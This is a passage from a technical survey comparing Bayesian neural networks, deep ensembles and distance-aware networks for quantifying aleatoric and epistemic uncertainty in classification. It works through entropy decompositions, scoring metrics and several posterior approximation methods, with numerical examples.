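# Second-order uncertainty in classification: Bayesian neural networks, deep ensembles and distance-aware deterministic networks compared

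## Distributions over class probabilities and how they are judged

A classifier, which sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, usually returns a class probability vector with one probability per class and a sum of one. For example, a neural network that sorts photographs of moles into benign and malignant might return (0.8, 0.2). The vector doesn't show why the network is uncertain. The network might return (0.5, 0.5) because its training data held thousands of similar moles, half of them malignant, or because the data held nothing like this photograph. More training photographs would help only in the second case.

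A method can separate the two cases by giving a distribution over class probability vectors instead of a single vector, which shows how uncertain the probabilities themselves are. Bayesian neural networks, deep ensembles and distance-aware deterministic networks all aim to do this, but they work in quite different ways and need very different amounts of computation.

With K classes, a vector of class probabilities θ = (θ₁, …, θ_K) has entries between zero and one that add up to one. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. For two classes, the simplex is a line segment with certainty of one class at each end. For three, it is a triangle whose corners each represent certainty of one class and whose centre is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). An ordinary classifier predicts a single point in the simplex for each input. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Label-wise Aleatoric and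 Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that this point cannot represent uncertainty about the prediction itself, because training has discarded every other candidate model.

A second-order distribution Q is a probability distribution over the simplex of class probabilities. *JUCAL* (2026) illustrates the main shapes Q can take with three classes, where the simplex is a triangle. A tight cluster in the middle represents confidence that the classes are about equally likely. Separate clusters at the corners represent confidence that one class is nearly certain, but uncertainty about which one. Mass spread over the whole triangle leaves open even whether the classes are about equally likely.

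A Bayesian network or an ensemble usually gives no formula for Q. What it provides is M concrete vectors from M members, a member being one sampled set of weights or one separately trained network. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, use the plain average of these vectors as the prediction:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta^{(m)}$$

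### Splitting the doubt in two

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the labels, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, which more data could in principle reduce.

The usual way to put numbers on them starts from Shannon entropy, $H(\theta) = -\sum_k \theta_k \log_2 \theta_k$, measured in bits. Entropy is zero at a corner of the simplex and reaches its maximum, log₂ K, at the centre. The entropy of the averaged prediction stands for total uncertainty, and a standard identity of information theory splits it:

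$$\underbrace{H(\bar\theta)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[H(\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here Y is the label, Θ is a vector drawn from Q, and I is their mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning Θ. With M members, I is the entropy of the average of their vectors minus the average of their entropies.

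Suppose there are two possible classes. For input A, every member predicts (0.5, 0.5). For input B, half the members predict (0.95, 0.05) and the other half (0.05, 0.95). The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) for both inputs, with an entropy of 1 bit, so a user who saw only that prediction could not tell the inputs apart. On input A each member's entropy is also 1 bit, so subtracting the members' average entropy from the entropy of the averaged prediction leaves 0. On input B each member is nearly certain, with an entropy of 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 ≈ 0.29 bits, so the same subtraction leaves about 0.71 bits.

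| | Input A: members agree on (0.5, 0.5) | Input B: members split between (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatoric part | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Epistemic part | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Total variance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.405 |

Hofman and colleagues interpret these quantities in terms of losses. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability vector and incurs a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability announced for the class that occurs. A forecaster who knows only Q minimizes the expected loss by announcing the average vector, and this expected loss equals the total entropy. If the forecaster learns the true vector first, the expected loss drops to the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the size of this reduction, which is 0.71 bits for input B and zero for input A, where the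 forecaster already knew the true vector.

Swap the logarithmic loss for squared error and the same game produces the variance measure in the lower half of the table. Let Y_k equal 1 if the label is class k and 0 otherwise. Sale and colleagues apply the law of total variance to each class and add up:

$$\underbrace{\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(Y_k)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\sum_k \mathbb{E}[\theta_k(1-\theta_k)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(\theta_k)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

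The variance-based epistemic term measures how widely the members' probabilities scatter. It usually rises and falls with the entropy-based term, mutual information, but the two can differ in size. If two members give (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), the epistemic variance is 0.005. If they give (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), the variance is the same, but the mutual information rises from 0.007 to 0.052 bits. Sale and colleagues prove that the variance term never changes when every member's probabilities shift by the same amount. Critics object to mutual information's sensitivity to such shifts, among other things, but it remains the most common measure in classification.

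The same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the model class and the available features, which is why Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention. For example, two moles that look identical in a photograph may look different under a microscope. In that case, more photographs could not remove the model's uncertainty, but adding microscope slides would reduce it.

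### Where the second-order distribution comes from

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Courtroom Analogy*, sort methods by how Q arises. In an explicit second-order method, the network outputs the parameters of a distribution over the simplex. The best-known example is evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018. Its network outputs K positive numbers α₁, …, α_K, which define a Dirichlet distribution. The mean probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of the α's, and a larger sum means a narrower distribution. Parameters of (100, 100) concentrate the distribution around (0.5, 0.5), much like the distribution for input A. Parameters of (0.12, 0.12) give the same mean but put most of the mass near the two ends, with almost the same variance as the distribution for input B.

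Evidential deep learning is fast because one run of the network yields the whole distribution. But each training photograph comes with one label, never with a distribution over probability vectors, and Yoon and Kim cite several papers that question whether epistemic uncertainty learned from such labels means anything. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, reports a general conclusion in the literature that evidential deep learning is unsuitable for quantifying epistemic uncertainty properly.

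Implicit second-order methods get their spread from varying the weights or the models, or from a distance, and never output Q. A Bayesian neural network puts a probability distribution over its weights instead of single values, and each draw of weights gives one class probability vector. A deep ensemble is several networks of the same design trained separately from different random starts, and each network gives one vector. A distance-aware network is a single deterministic network whose uncertainty depends on how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The features are the internal vector computed just before the last layer.

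Ensemble members' predictions can be used directly in the formulas above, but distances are harder to use. Yoon and Kim note that distance-aware methods produce a proximity score and no explicit distribution over class probabilities. Hoarau adds that the score is typically unbounded or lacks theoretical justification, although it can still rank inputs coherently. Some researchers build a second-order distribution from the distances afterwards. Without one, a distance-aware network and an ensemble can be compared only by how they rank inputs or by the quality of their class probabilities.

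### Yardsticks

Test sets contain inputs and labels, but not the correct epistemic uncertainty for each input. In *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring*, Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2025) observe that on real data even the true probability of a misclassification cannot be obtained. Researchers therefore score uncertainty estimates indirectly, by their consequences.

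Negative log-likelihood is the average, over N test inputs, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \hat p_n(y_n)$$

A prediction of (0.95, 0.05) has a negative log-likelihood of 0.05 if the first class occurs and 3.0 if the second does, whereas (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.69 either way. Negative log-likelihood is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) notes that it can over-emphasise very small probabilities. Lowering the probability of the true class from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the score from 4.6 to 9.2, so an average does not show whether a method is mildly wrong everywhere or disastrously wrong on a few inputs.

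The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the vector that has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat p_{nk}-y_{nk})^2$$

The Brier score is also strictly proper. Because it is bounded, lowering the probability of the true class from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises it only from 1.96 to 2.00 in a two-class problem. Published scores are not always comparable. Ovadia and colleagues, like Valdenegro-Toro (2026) in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, divide the sum of squared errors by the number of classes, while *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) does not. On a ten-class problem, the two conventions differ by a factor of ten. According to Ovadia and colleagues, the Brier score largely fails to measure the quality of probabilities for very rare or very frequent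 events.

A larger problem with both scores is that researchers compute them on the averaged prediction. Inputs A and B both have an average of (0.5, 0.5), so they receive identical scores whatever the label is. A method can therefore score very well even if its estimates of epistemic uncertainty are useless.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the predictions made with 70% confidence, about 70% should be right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts predictions into S bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

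$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_s)-\mathrm{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 300 at confidence 0.6, of which 180 are right. The first bin is overconfident by 0.1 and the second is perfectly calibrated, so the ECE is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The ECE depends on the choice of bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a wide bin. *VOLTA* (2026) uses 15 bins of equal width.

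ECE does not measure whether the predictions are informative. Ovadia and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the overall class frequencies for every input. If 70% of moles are benign, predicting (0.7, 0.3) for every photograph is perfectly calibrated but useless. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism of ECE and contrasts it with the Brier score, which is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies.

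Ordinary calibration does not test the second layer either. If a test set contains equal numbers of inputs like A and B, and the first class occurs for 40% of the A's and 60% of the B's, then it occurs half the time overall. A prediction of 0.5 therefore passes, even though it is wrong for each kind. Hoarau proposes a stricter condition, epistemic calibration, which requires that among inputs receiving the same second-order distribution, the observed frequency equals the mean of that distribution. He shows that this holds exactly when the reported variance matches the average squared gap between the members' probabilities and the observed frequency. For the B's, the reported variance is 0.2025 per class and the average squared gap is 0.2125, so the method fails this condition. If a method is epistemically calibrated, the spread gives no information about the label beyond what the mean gives,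 so any use it has must be for something else, such as deciding where to collect more data.

Selective prediction tests whether a classifier's errors fall on the inputs with the highest uncertainty. The evaluator ranks the test inputs by an uncertainty score, withholds the answers on the most uncertain ones, and measures accuracy on the rest. If a classifier gets 80 of 100 inputs right and the 20 most uncertain inputs contain 15 of its 20 errors, accuracy on the remaining 80 rises to 94%. Repeating this at every rejection rate gives an accuracy-rejection curve, which the area under it summarizes. The curve depends only on the order of the inputs, so dividing every score by a thousand would not change it. The area also depends on the classifier's accuracy, because a more accurate classifier starts higher regardless of the quality of its uncertainty scores. Hofman and colleagues add that the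 best ranking depends on the user's loss, so error rate and log loss call for different uncertainty measures.

The last measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Theory supports using AUROC when the positives are misclassified inputs. Pignet and colleagues prove that, for two classes, a score maximises AUROC exactly when it ranks inputs in the order of their true misclassification probabilities, even though those probabilities cannot be observed.

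In the literature on epistemic uncertainty, the positives are more often out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a source unlike the training data. Log-likelihood, Brier score and ECE can't be computed for these inputs, since an image of a house number has no correct label for a network that sorts animals. The standard protocol is to run the network on its own test set and on a foreign data set, compute the epistemic part of the uncertainty for every input, and report how well that number separates the two groups. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) describe this protocol in *probly*, a software package for comparing uncertainty methods. For selective prediction, the package uses total uncertainty, because errors come from ambiguous labels as well as from epistemic uncertainty.

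AUROC depends only on how the uncertainty values rank the inputs. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) objects that a good AUROC therefore doesn't show whether those values match actual error rates. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a further problem with out-of-distribution inputs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Neither uncertainty about the label nor distance in feature space is the same as coming from a different distribution. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently assign an aeroplane to one of the two classes if it happens to share the features that separate them, and a genuinely ambiguous animal from the classifier's own test set will then look more out-of-distribution than the aeroplane.

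Li and colleagues tested a common distance score on a small image network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The score detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the training task didn't require features that distinguish dogs from cats. In larger networks, they found that the feature directions most useful for detecting one foreign data set did worse on others. An AUROC for detecting foreign data therefore depends on which foreign data set the experimenter picks.

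## Bayesian neural networks: how they are built and what is proved about them

Ordinary training finds one value for each of a network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Many other settings of the weights usually fit the training data about as well, but they may give different predictions for an input unlike anything in that data. A Bayesian neural network assigns a probability to every setting and measures its epistemic uncertainty by how much the predictions of the probable settings differ.

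### From prior to prediction

Let w stand for all the weights together and D for the training data. The prior p(w) is a distribution over the weights that the researcher picks before training, usually a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in the training data. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

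$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{Z},\qquad Z=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

To classify a new input x, the network averages the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. In practice the average runs over M sampled settings:

$$p(y=k\mid x,D)=\int p(y=k\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta^{(m)}_k,\qquad \theta^{(m)}=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(f_{w_m}(x)\bigr)$$

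Here f_w(x) is the vector of logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Each sampled w_m gives one point on the simplex, and the entropy and variance formulas apply to the set of these points. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) describes the exact average as an ensemble of infinitely many networks.

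A classifier with a single weight can show the whole procedure. Suppose the probability that a mole is malignant is sigmoid(wx), where x is one measurement and sigmoid(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The weight w can only be −2, 0 or 2, each with prior probability 1/3, and the training data consist of one malignant mole with x = 1. Under the three values of w, the probability that this mole is malignant is 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. Dividing these by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 0.08, 0.33 and 0.59. For a new mole with x = 3, the three values predict 0.002, 0.50 and 0.998, and the average weighted by the posterior is 0.75. With ten malignant moles at x = 1 instead of one, w = 2 has a posterior probability above 0.99, and the posterior-weighted spread of the predictions at x = 3 almost vanishes.

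At x = 0 all three settings predict 0.5, as any model of this form must, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero even though the data contain no mole with x = 0. The posterior represents uncertainty only among the models that the researcher allowed.

Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Laplace Redux* that the usual classification loss is minus the log of the likelihood, and that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Ordinary training therefore finds the peak of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Exploring the posterior around and beyond the peak is hard because Z is an integral over every weight and a modern network has millions of them, so all practical Bayesian networks approximate the posterior.

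### Five ways to approximate the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to sampling the true posterior. It treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is minus the log of the posterior, so probable weights lie in valleys. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, computes its path in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the computed path. Repeating this many times yields samples from the posterior. Each small step requires the slope of the landscape computed over the entire training set. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, call this computationally intractable for modern networks. Gillis and Trappenberg treat long runs of the algorithm as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

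Stochastic-gradient versions of these samplers estimate the gradient from small batches of data. One of them, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, adds random noise to each training update so that the weights keep moving through the posterior instead of settling at its peak. Maddox and colleagues note that such methods sample the posterior exactly only in the limit of infinitely small steps, and that practical step sizes introduce errors.

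Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The researcher picks a simple family of distributions q(w) and searches it for the one closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), which is the average of log q − log p under q. In the mean-field version, q gives each weight its own independent Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The unknown Z looks like an obstacle, but an identity isolates it:

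$$\log Z=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D\mid w)]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\bigr)$$

The last term is never negative, so the first part is a lower bound on log Z. Since log Z doesn't depend on q, raising the bound reduces the last term by the same amount, which brings q closer to the posterior. Within the bound, one term rewards fitting the data and the other penalises moving away from the prior.

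Bayes by Backprop, the algorithm of Blundell and colleagues, maximises this bound by gradient-based training. At each update it draws a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for every weight, sets w = μ + σε, runs the network with those weights, and adjusts μ and σ along the gradient. Because all the randomness is in ε, ordinary backpropagation can compute the gradients for μ and σ. Each weight now needs two parameters instead of one, so a network with 10 million weights becomes a model with 20 million parameters. Valdenegro-Toro also reports this doubling.

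The independence assumption does more damage than the extra parameters. Textbooks often warn that mean-field inference makes the posterior too narrow. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show that this holds for the weights but not for predictions on familiar data. Consider a linear model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with a prior variance of 1 for each weight and a noise variance of 1. Train it on ten points, five at (1, 1) and five at (−1, −1). These data determine the sum w₁ + w₂ quite well and leave the difference w₁ − w₂ as uncertain as it was before. Independent Gaussians can't represent that combination:

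| Variance of the prediction | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| At (1, 1), like the training data | 0.095 | 0.182 |
| At (1, −1), unlike the training data | 2.0 | 0.182 |

Mean-field inference is almost twice as uncertain as it should be on familiar inputs and eleven times too certain on the unfamiliar one. Worse, its epistemic uncertainty doesn't distinguish the two, which is its purpose. Odgers and colleagues prove that for Bayesian linear regression with a prior of this kind, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is at least as large as the exact variance. For example, if each input has length 1, spread evenly over 1,000 weights, ten training points along one direction reduce the exact variance from 1 to 0.09 but the mean-field variance only to 0.99. The proof doesn't extend to deep classifiers.

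Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at every training update to discourage overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, leaves it on at prediction time. The user runs the same photograph through the network perhaps 50 times, with different units off each time, and treats the 50 outputs as members. Gal and Ghahramani justified this as variational inference with a q that mixes zero and a learned value. The method adds no parameters and works with any network trained with dropout. But if the dropout rate is fixed, the amount of random switching stays the same however large the training set is. A later variant, concrete dropout, learns the rate.

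SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian, builds a Gaussian from the path that training takes. Maddox and colleagues start from a trained network and continue training with a constant, fairly high learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around a region of good solutions. The algorithm records the average weights w̄, the variance of each weight (the diagonal matrix Σ_diag), and the last K deviations from the running average, which form the columns of a matrix D̂. A sample from the posterior is then

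$$\tilde w=\bar w+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D z_2$$

where z₁ holds one standard Gaussian number per weight and z₂ only K of them. Each number in z₂ moves all the weights at once along a direction that training itself took, so SWAG can represent weights that vary together. The price is storage for K + 2 copies of the network. The justification is mostly empirical. Maddox and colleagues found that the assumptions of an earlier theory, under which the training path would sample the posterior, don't hold for deep networks. On a 164-layer image classifier, though, the fitted Gaussian matched the shape of the posterior closely along the directions they plotted.

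The Laplace approximation starts from the finished network. It places a Gaussian at the MAP weights and takes its covariance from the curvature of the loss there:

$$p(w\mid D)\approx\mathcal N\bigl(w_{\text{MAP}},\,H^{-1}\bigr),\qquad H=\nabla^2_w\,\text{loss}(w)\big|_{w_{\text{MAP}}}$$

The Gaussian is narrow where the loss rises steeply as a weight moves, because the data determine that weight well, and wide where the loss is flat. The method requires no retraining, so a user can apply it to a downloaded network.

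The Hessian H has one row and one column per weight, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. One approximation keeps only the diagonal, which discards all correlations between weights. Another, Kronecker-factored curvature, treats layers as independent and writes each layer's block as a product of two small matrices. A third option is to fix all layers except the last at their trained values. With 512 features and ten classes, the last layer has 5,120 weights and its Hessian has about 26 million entries, which an ordinary computer can store and invert. Daxberger and colleagues compared many combinations and recommend the last-layer version with Kronecker factors as the default. Applied to an already trained network, it usually did better than treating all the weights probabilistically, which tended to underfit.

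Sampling weights from a Laplace posterior and plugging them into the full network can work poorly, because the usual approximation to H effectively assumes that the network is linear in its weights. The remedy is to predict with the linear network too, replacing f_w(x) by its first-order expansion around the MAP weights. For the last-layer version this expansion is exact, since the logits are linear in the last layer's weights. In both cases the logits for an input follow a Gaussian.

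### What weight uncertainty does to a probability

With two classes, one logit a determines the prediction through sigmoid(a). Suppose the approximate posterior makes a Gaussian with mean m and variance v. In the last-layer version, if φ is the feature vector and the weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, then m = μᵀφ and v = φᵀΣφ. The average of sigmoid(a) over this Gaussian has no exact formula, but Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use an approximation from the early 1990s. The sigmoid almost coincides with Φ(√(π/8)·a), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and averaging Φ over a Gaussian gives another Φ:

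$$\int \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\pi/8}\;a\right)\mathcal N(a\mid m,v)\,da=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\pi/8}\;m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

Swapping Φ back for the sigmoid gives the shrinkage formula:

$$p\approx\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

For m = 3 and v = 0, the probability is sigmoid(3) = 0.95. For m = 3 and v = 10, the divisor is √4.93 = 2.22, the logit shrinks to 1.35 and the probability falls to 0.79. The divisor is positive, so the logit never changes sign and the predicted class stays the same. Adding this kind of uncertainty to a network therefore does not reduce its accuracy. Kristiadi and colleagues contrast this with Monte Carlo dropout, which can move the decision boundary.

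The shrunken probability is still a single vector, and a network with m = 1.35 and v = 0 would also give 0.79. The second-order information is in the Gaussian. With m = 3 and v = 10, logits one standard deviation either side of the mean correspond to probabilities of 0.46 and 0.998. Sampling logits from the Gaussian gives the members needed for the entropy decomposition. Alternatively, the Laplace bridge, a formula included in Daxberger and colleagues' software, converts the Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution.

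### Far from the training data

Most image networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks become arbitrarily confident as an input moves away from the origin.

For a fixed pattern of active and inactive units, a ReLU network computes Vx + b, a matrix times the input plus a constant vector. These patterns divide the input space into finitely many convex regions. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the point αx moves along a straight line, which can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it. Because there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one, and from then on every logit changes at a constant rate. Softmax depends only on the differences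 between logits, and the lead of the fastest-growing logit increases without limit, so the probability of its class tends to 1, whether or not the training data contained any such input. If the malignant and benign logits start equal and the malignant one gains 0.5 on the other for every unit of α, the probability of malignancy is 0.73 at α = 2 and 0.99995 at α = 20.

The theorem requires that no two rows of V be identical, since two classes with identical rows would never separate. Hein and colleagues regard this as a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The result also holds under temperature scaling, a popular calibration method that divides all logits by one constant, because the gap still grows without limit. The main restriction is that the theorem needs unbounded inputs, whereas pixel values lie between fixed limits. However, Hein and colleagues did find overconfident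 predictions when they scaled images and then clipped the pixels to the permitted range.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights bounds this confidence in the two-class case. Along the same line, the features φ eventually grow in proportion to α, and so does the mean logit m = μᵀφ. The variance v = φᵀΣφ grows with α², which means that its square root in the shrinkage formula also grows in proportion to α. Numerator and denominator keep pace, and the shrunken logit approaches a constant. Since m is at most ‖μ‖·‖φ‖ in size, and v is at least λ_min(Σ)·‖φ‖², where λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ (its variance in the direction where it is narrowest),

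$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\text{confidence}(\alpha x)\;\le\;\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi/8\;\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

A second theorem gives a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the weights. Both theorems concern the approximate formula with two classes, and they hold for any Gaussian with positive variance in every direction, even if it is an inaccurate posterior.

How much protection this offers depends on Σ. With ‖μ‖ = 2, the bound is 0.83 if the smallest variance is 4 and 0.96 if it is 1. If the smallest variance is 0.01, the bound is still valid but indistinguishable from 1, so it is useless in practice.

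The experiments support this. Kristiadi and colleagues built two-class problems from pairs of easily confused classes in four image data sets, then tested the networks on images of random noise with pixel values scaled up 100 times. The ordinary networks had an average confidence of at least 98.8% on the noise, where 50% would be ideal. The last-layer Laplace approximation cut this to 50.6% for a pair of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and to 67.5% for a pair of handwritten digits from MNIST.

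With all ten classes and noise scaled up 2,000 times, the last-layer method's confidence fell to 17.4% on CIFAR-10, close to the ideal of 10%, but stayed at 99.9% on MNIST, no better than the ordinary network. A Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation over all layers gave confidences of 55.6% on MNIST but 61.8% on CIFAR-10. The setup favoured the Bayesian methods, because the researchers chose the prior variance partly by how uncertain the network was on unscaled noise images.

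In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig explain why their first remedy is only partial. The variance of a network with finitely many ReLU features grows with α², which is just enough to stop the confidence from rising but too little to bring it down. They add a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, that corresponds to infinitely many ReLU features placed at ever greater distances from the data. Its variance grows with α³. The shrunken logit then behaves like α/α^1.5, which tends to zero, and they prove that the class probabilities become equal for any number of classes. The added process does not change the mean logits and has almost no effect near the training data, so users can attach it to an already trained Bayesian network.

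These results concern inputs that move away from the data along a straight line to infinity in input space, so they don't cover an unfamiliar photograph with ordinary pixel values. A last-layer method also uses only the input's features, so an aeroplane image with the same features as a cat image gets the same m and v.

### Prior, temperature and the region covered

The prior directly affects the reported uncertainty. For the Laplace approximation, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence falls steadily as the prior variance rises, and returns to that of the ordinary network as the variance goes to zero. The change affects inputs near the training data as well as distant ones, so a variance large enough to give suitably low confidence on noise may make the network underconfident on its test set. Choosing the variance by the likelihood on validation data doesn't solve this, because validation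 data lie close to the training data and contain no information about distant inputs.

If the prior and likelihood are right and the computation is exact, the posterior from Bayes' rule should give the best predictions on average. In practice, researchers have often obtained better predictions by sharpening it. A posterior with temperature T is

$$p_T(w\mid D)\;\propto\;\bigl[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr]^{1/T}$$

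and is cold if T is below 1. In the one-weight example, T = 0.5 squares the posterior probabilities of 0.08, 0.33 and 0.59 and rescales them to 0.01, 0.24 and 0.75. Wenzel and colleagues drew attention to the benefit of cooling in 2020 under the name cold posterior effect, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) review rival explanations of the cold posterior effect in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*. The prior may be wrong, or the likelihood may be wrong because benchmark images are filtered and cleaned, which makes their labels less noisy than the model assumes. Izmailov and colleagues traced the effect in their 2021 experiments largely to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image. But Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that the effect could persist even with a principled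 Bayesian treatment of augmentation. The remaining explanation is error in the approximation to the posterior.

To separate the effects of the prior from those of the approximation, Cheng and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. They combined seven approximation methods with four families of prior and varied the temperature T from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The choice of prior family had little effect on any result, but the choice of method had a large one. Mean-field methods improved greatly with cooling but still had the weakest overall performance at their best temperatures. Methods that train several networks together, with a force that pushes them apart, were much less sensitive to temperature.

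This is decent evidence that the approximation matters, but it doesn't rule out the prior as a cause. The experiments held each prior's scale fixed and tested only simple prior families, and Fortuin and colleagues had earlier found that heavy-tailed priors did help when the posterior was approximated with a more accurate sampling method.

The linear example above shows how a bad approximation can produce the effect. Odgers and colleagues prove that in their setting temperature simply multiplies the mean-field variance by T. At T = 0.52, the variance at the familiar point (1, 1) drops from 0.182 to 0.095, the correct value. At (1, −1) it also drops to 0.095, but the correct value there is 2. Cooling therefore corrects the predictions that a normal test set measures but worsens those for unfamiliar inputs. Consistent with this, Odgers and colleagues find that a warm posterior, with T above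 1, suits out-of-distribution inputs better.

As T approaches zero, all the weight samples converge on the MAP estimate, so mutual information, a measure of second-order uncertainty, goes to zero for every input. Cheng and colleagues used measures that score only the averaged prediction, so tuning T on them may produce a Bayesian network that scores well but has almost no epistemic uncertainty left.

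Most of the approximations also describe the posterior around only one of its many separate peaks, as Daxberger and colleagues note for Laplace, mean-field and SWAG. Some of the other peaks would add nothing, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function. But others correspond to networks that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere, and a Gaussian around one peak misses that disagreement.

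Long sampling runs can reach several peaks, and so can a collection of separately trained networks, although researchers dispute whether such a collection counts as Bayesian. Daxberger and colleagues argue from their own experiments that covering a single peak may be less limiting than it sounds, because even small changes to the weights can alter the network's function in complex ways. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude instead from their survey that methods covering several peaks with complete networks consistently give the strongest uncertainty estimates. One can also fit a SWAG or Laplace Gaussian around each of several trained networks, which takes several times as much training.

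### Fewer parameters through low rank

In *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, Toure and Stephens (2026) try to reduce the number of parameters that mean-field inference needs and to restore some of the correlations between weights. For a layer with m inputs and n outputs, they write the m × n weight matrix as W = ABᵀ, where A has m rows, B has n rows and both have only r columns, and place independent Gaussians on the entries of A and B. For m = n = 512 and r = 16, ordinary mean-field inference needs 524,288 parameters for the layer. The factored version needs 32,768, an eighth of the number in a non-Bayesian layer.

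The entries of W are no longer independent, because changing one entry of A changes a whole row of W. W can also only have rank r or less. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix of rank 1 must have equal products along its two diagonals, and a matrix with entries drawn from a Gaussian has essentially no chance of meeting that condition exactly. The posterior therefore puts all its probability on a set with zero volume in the space of matrices. Mathematicians call such a distribution singular, which explains the paper's title.

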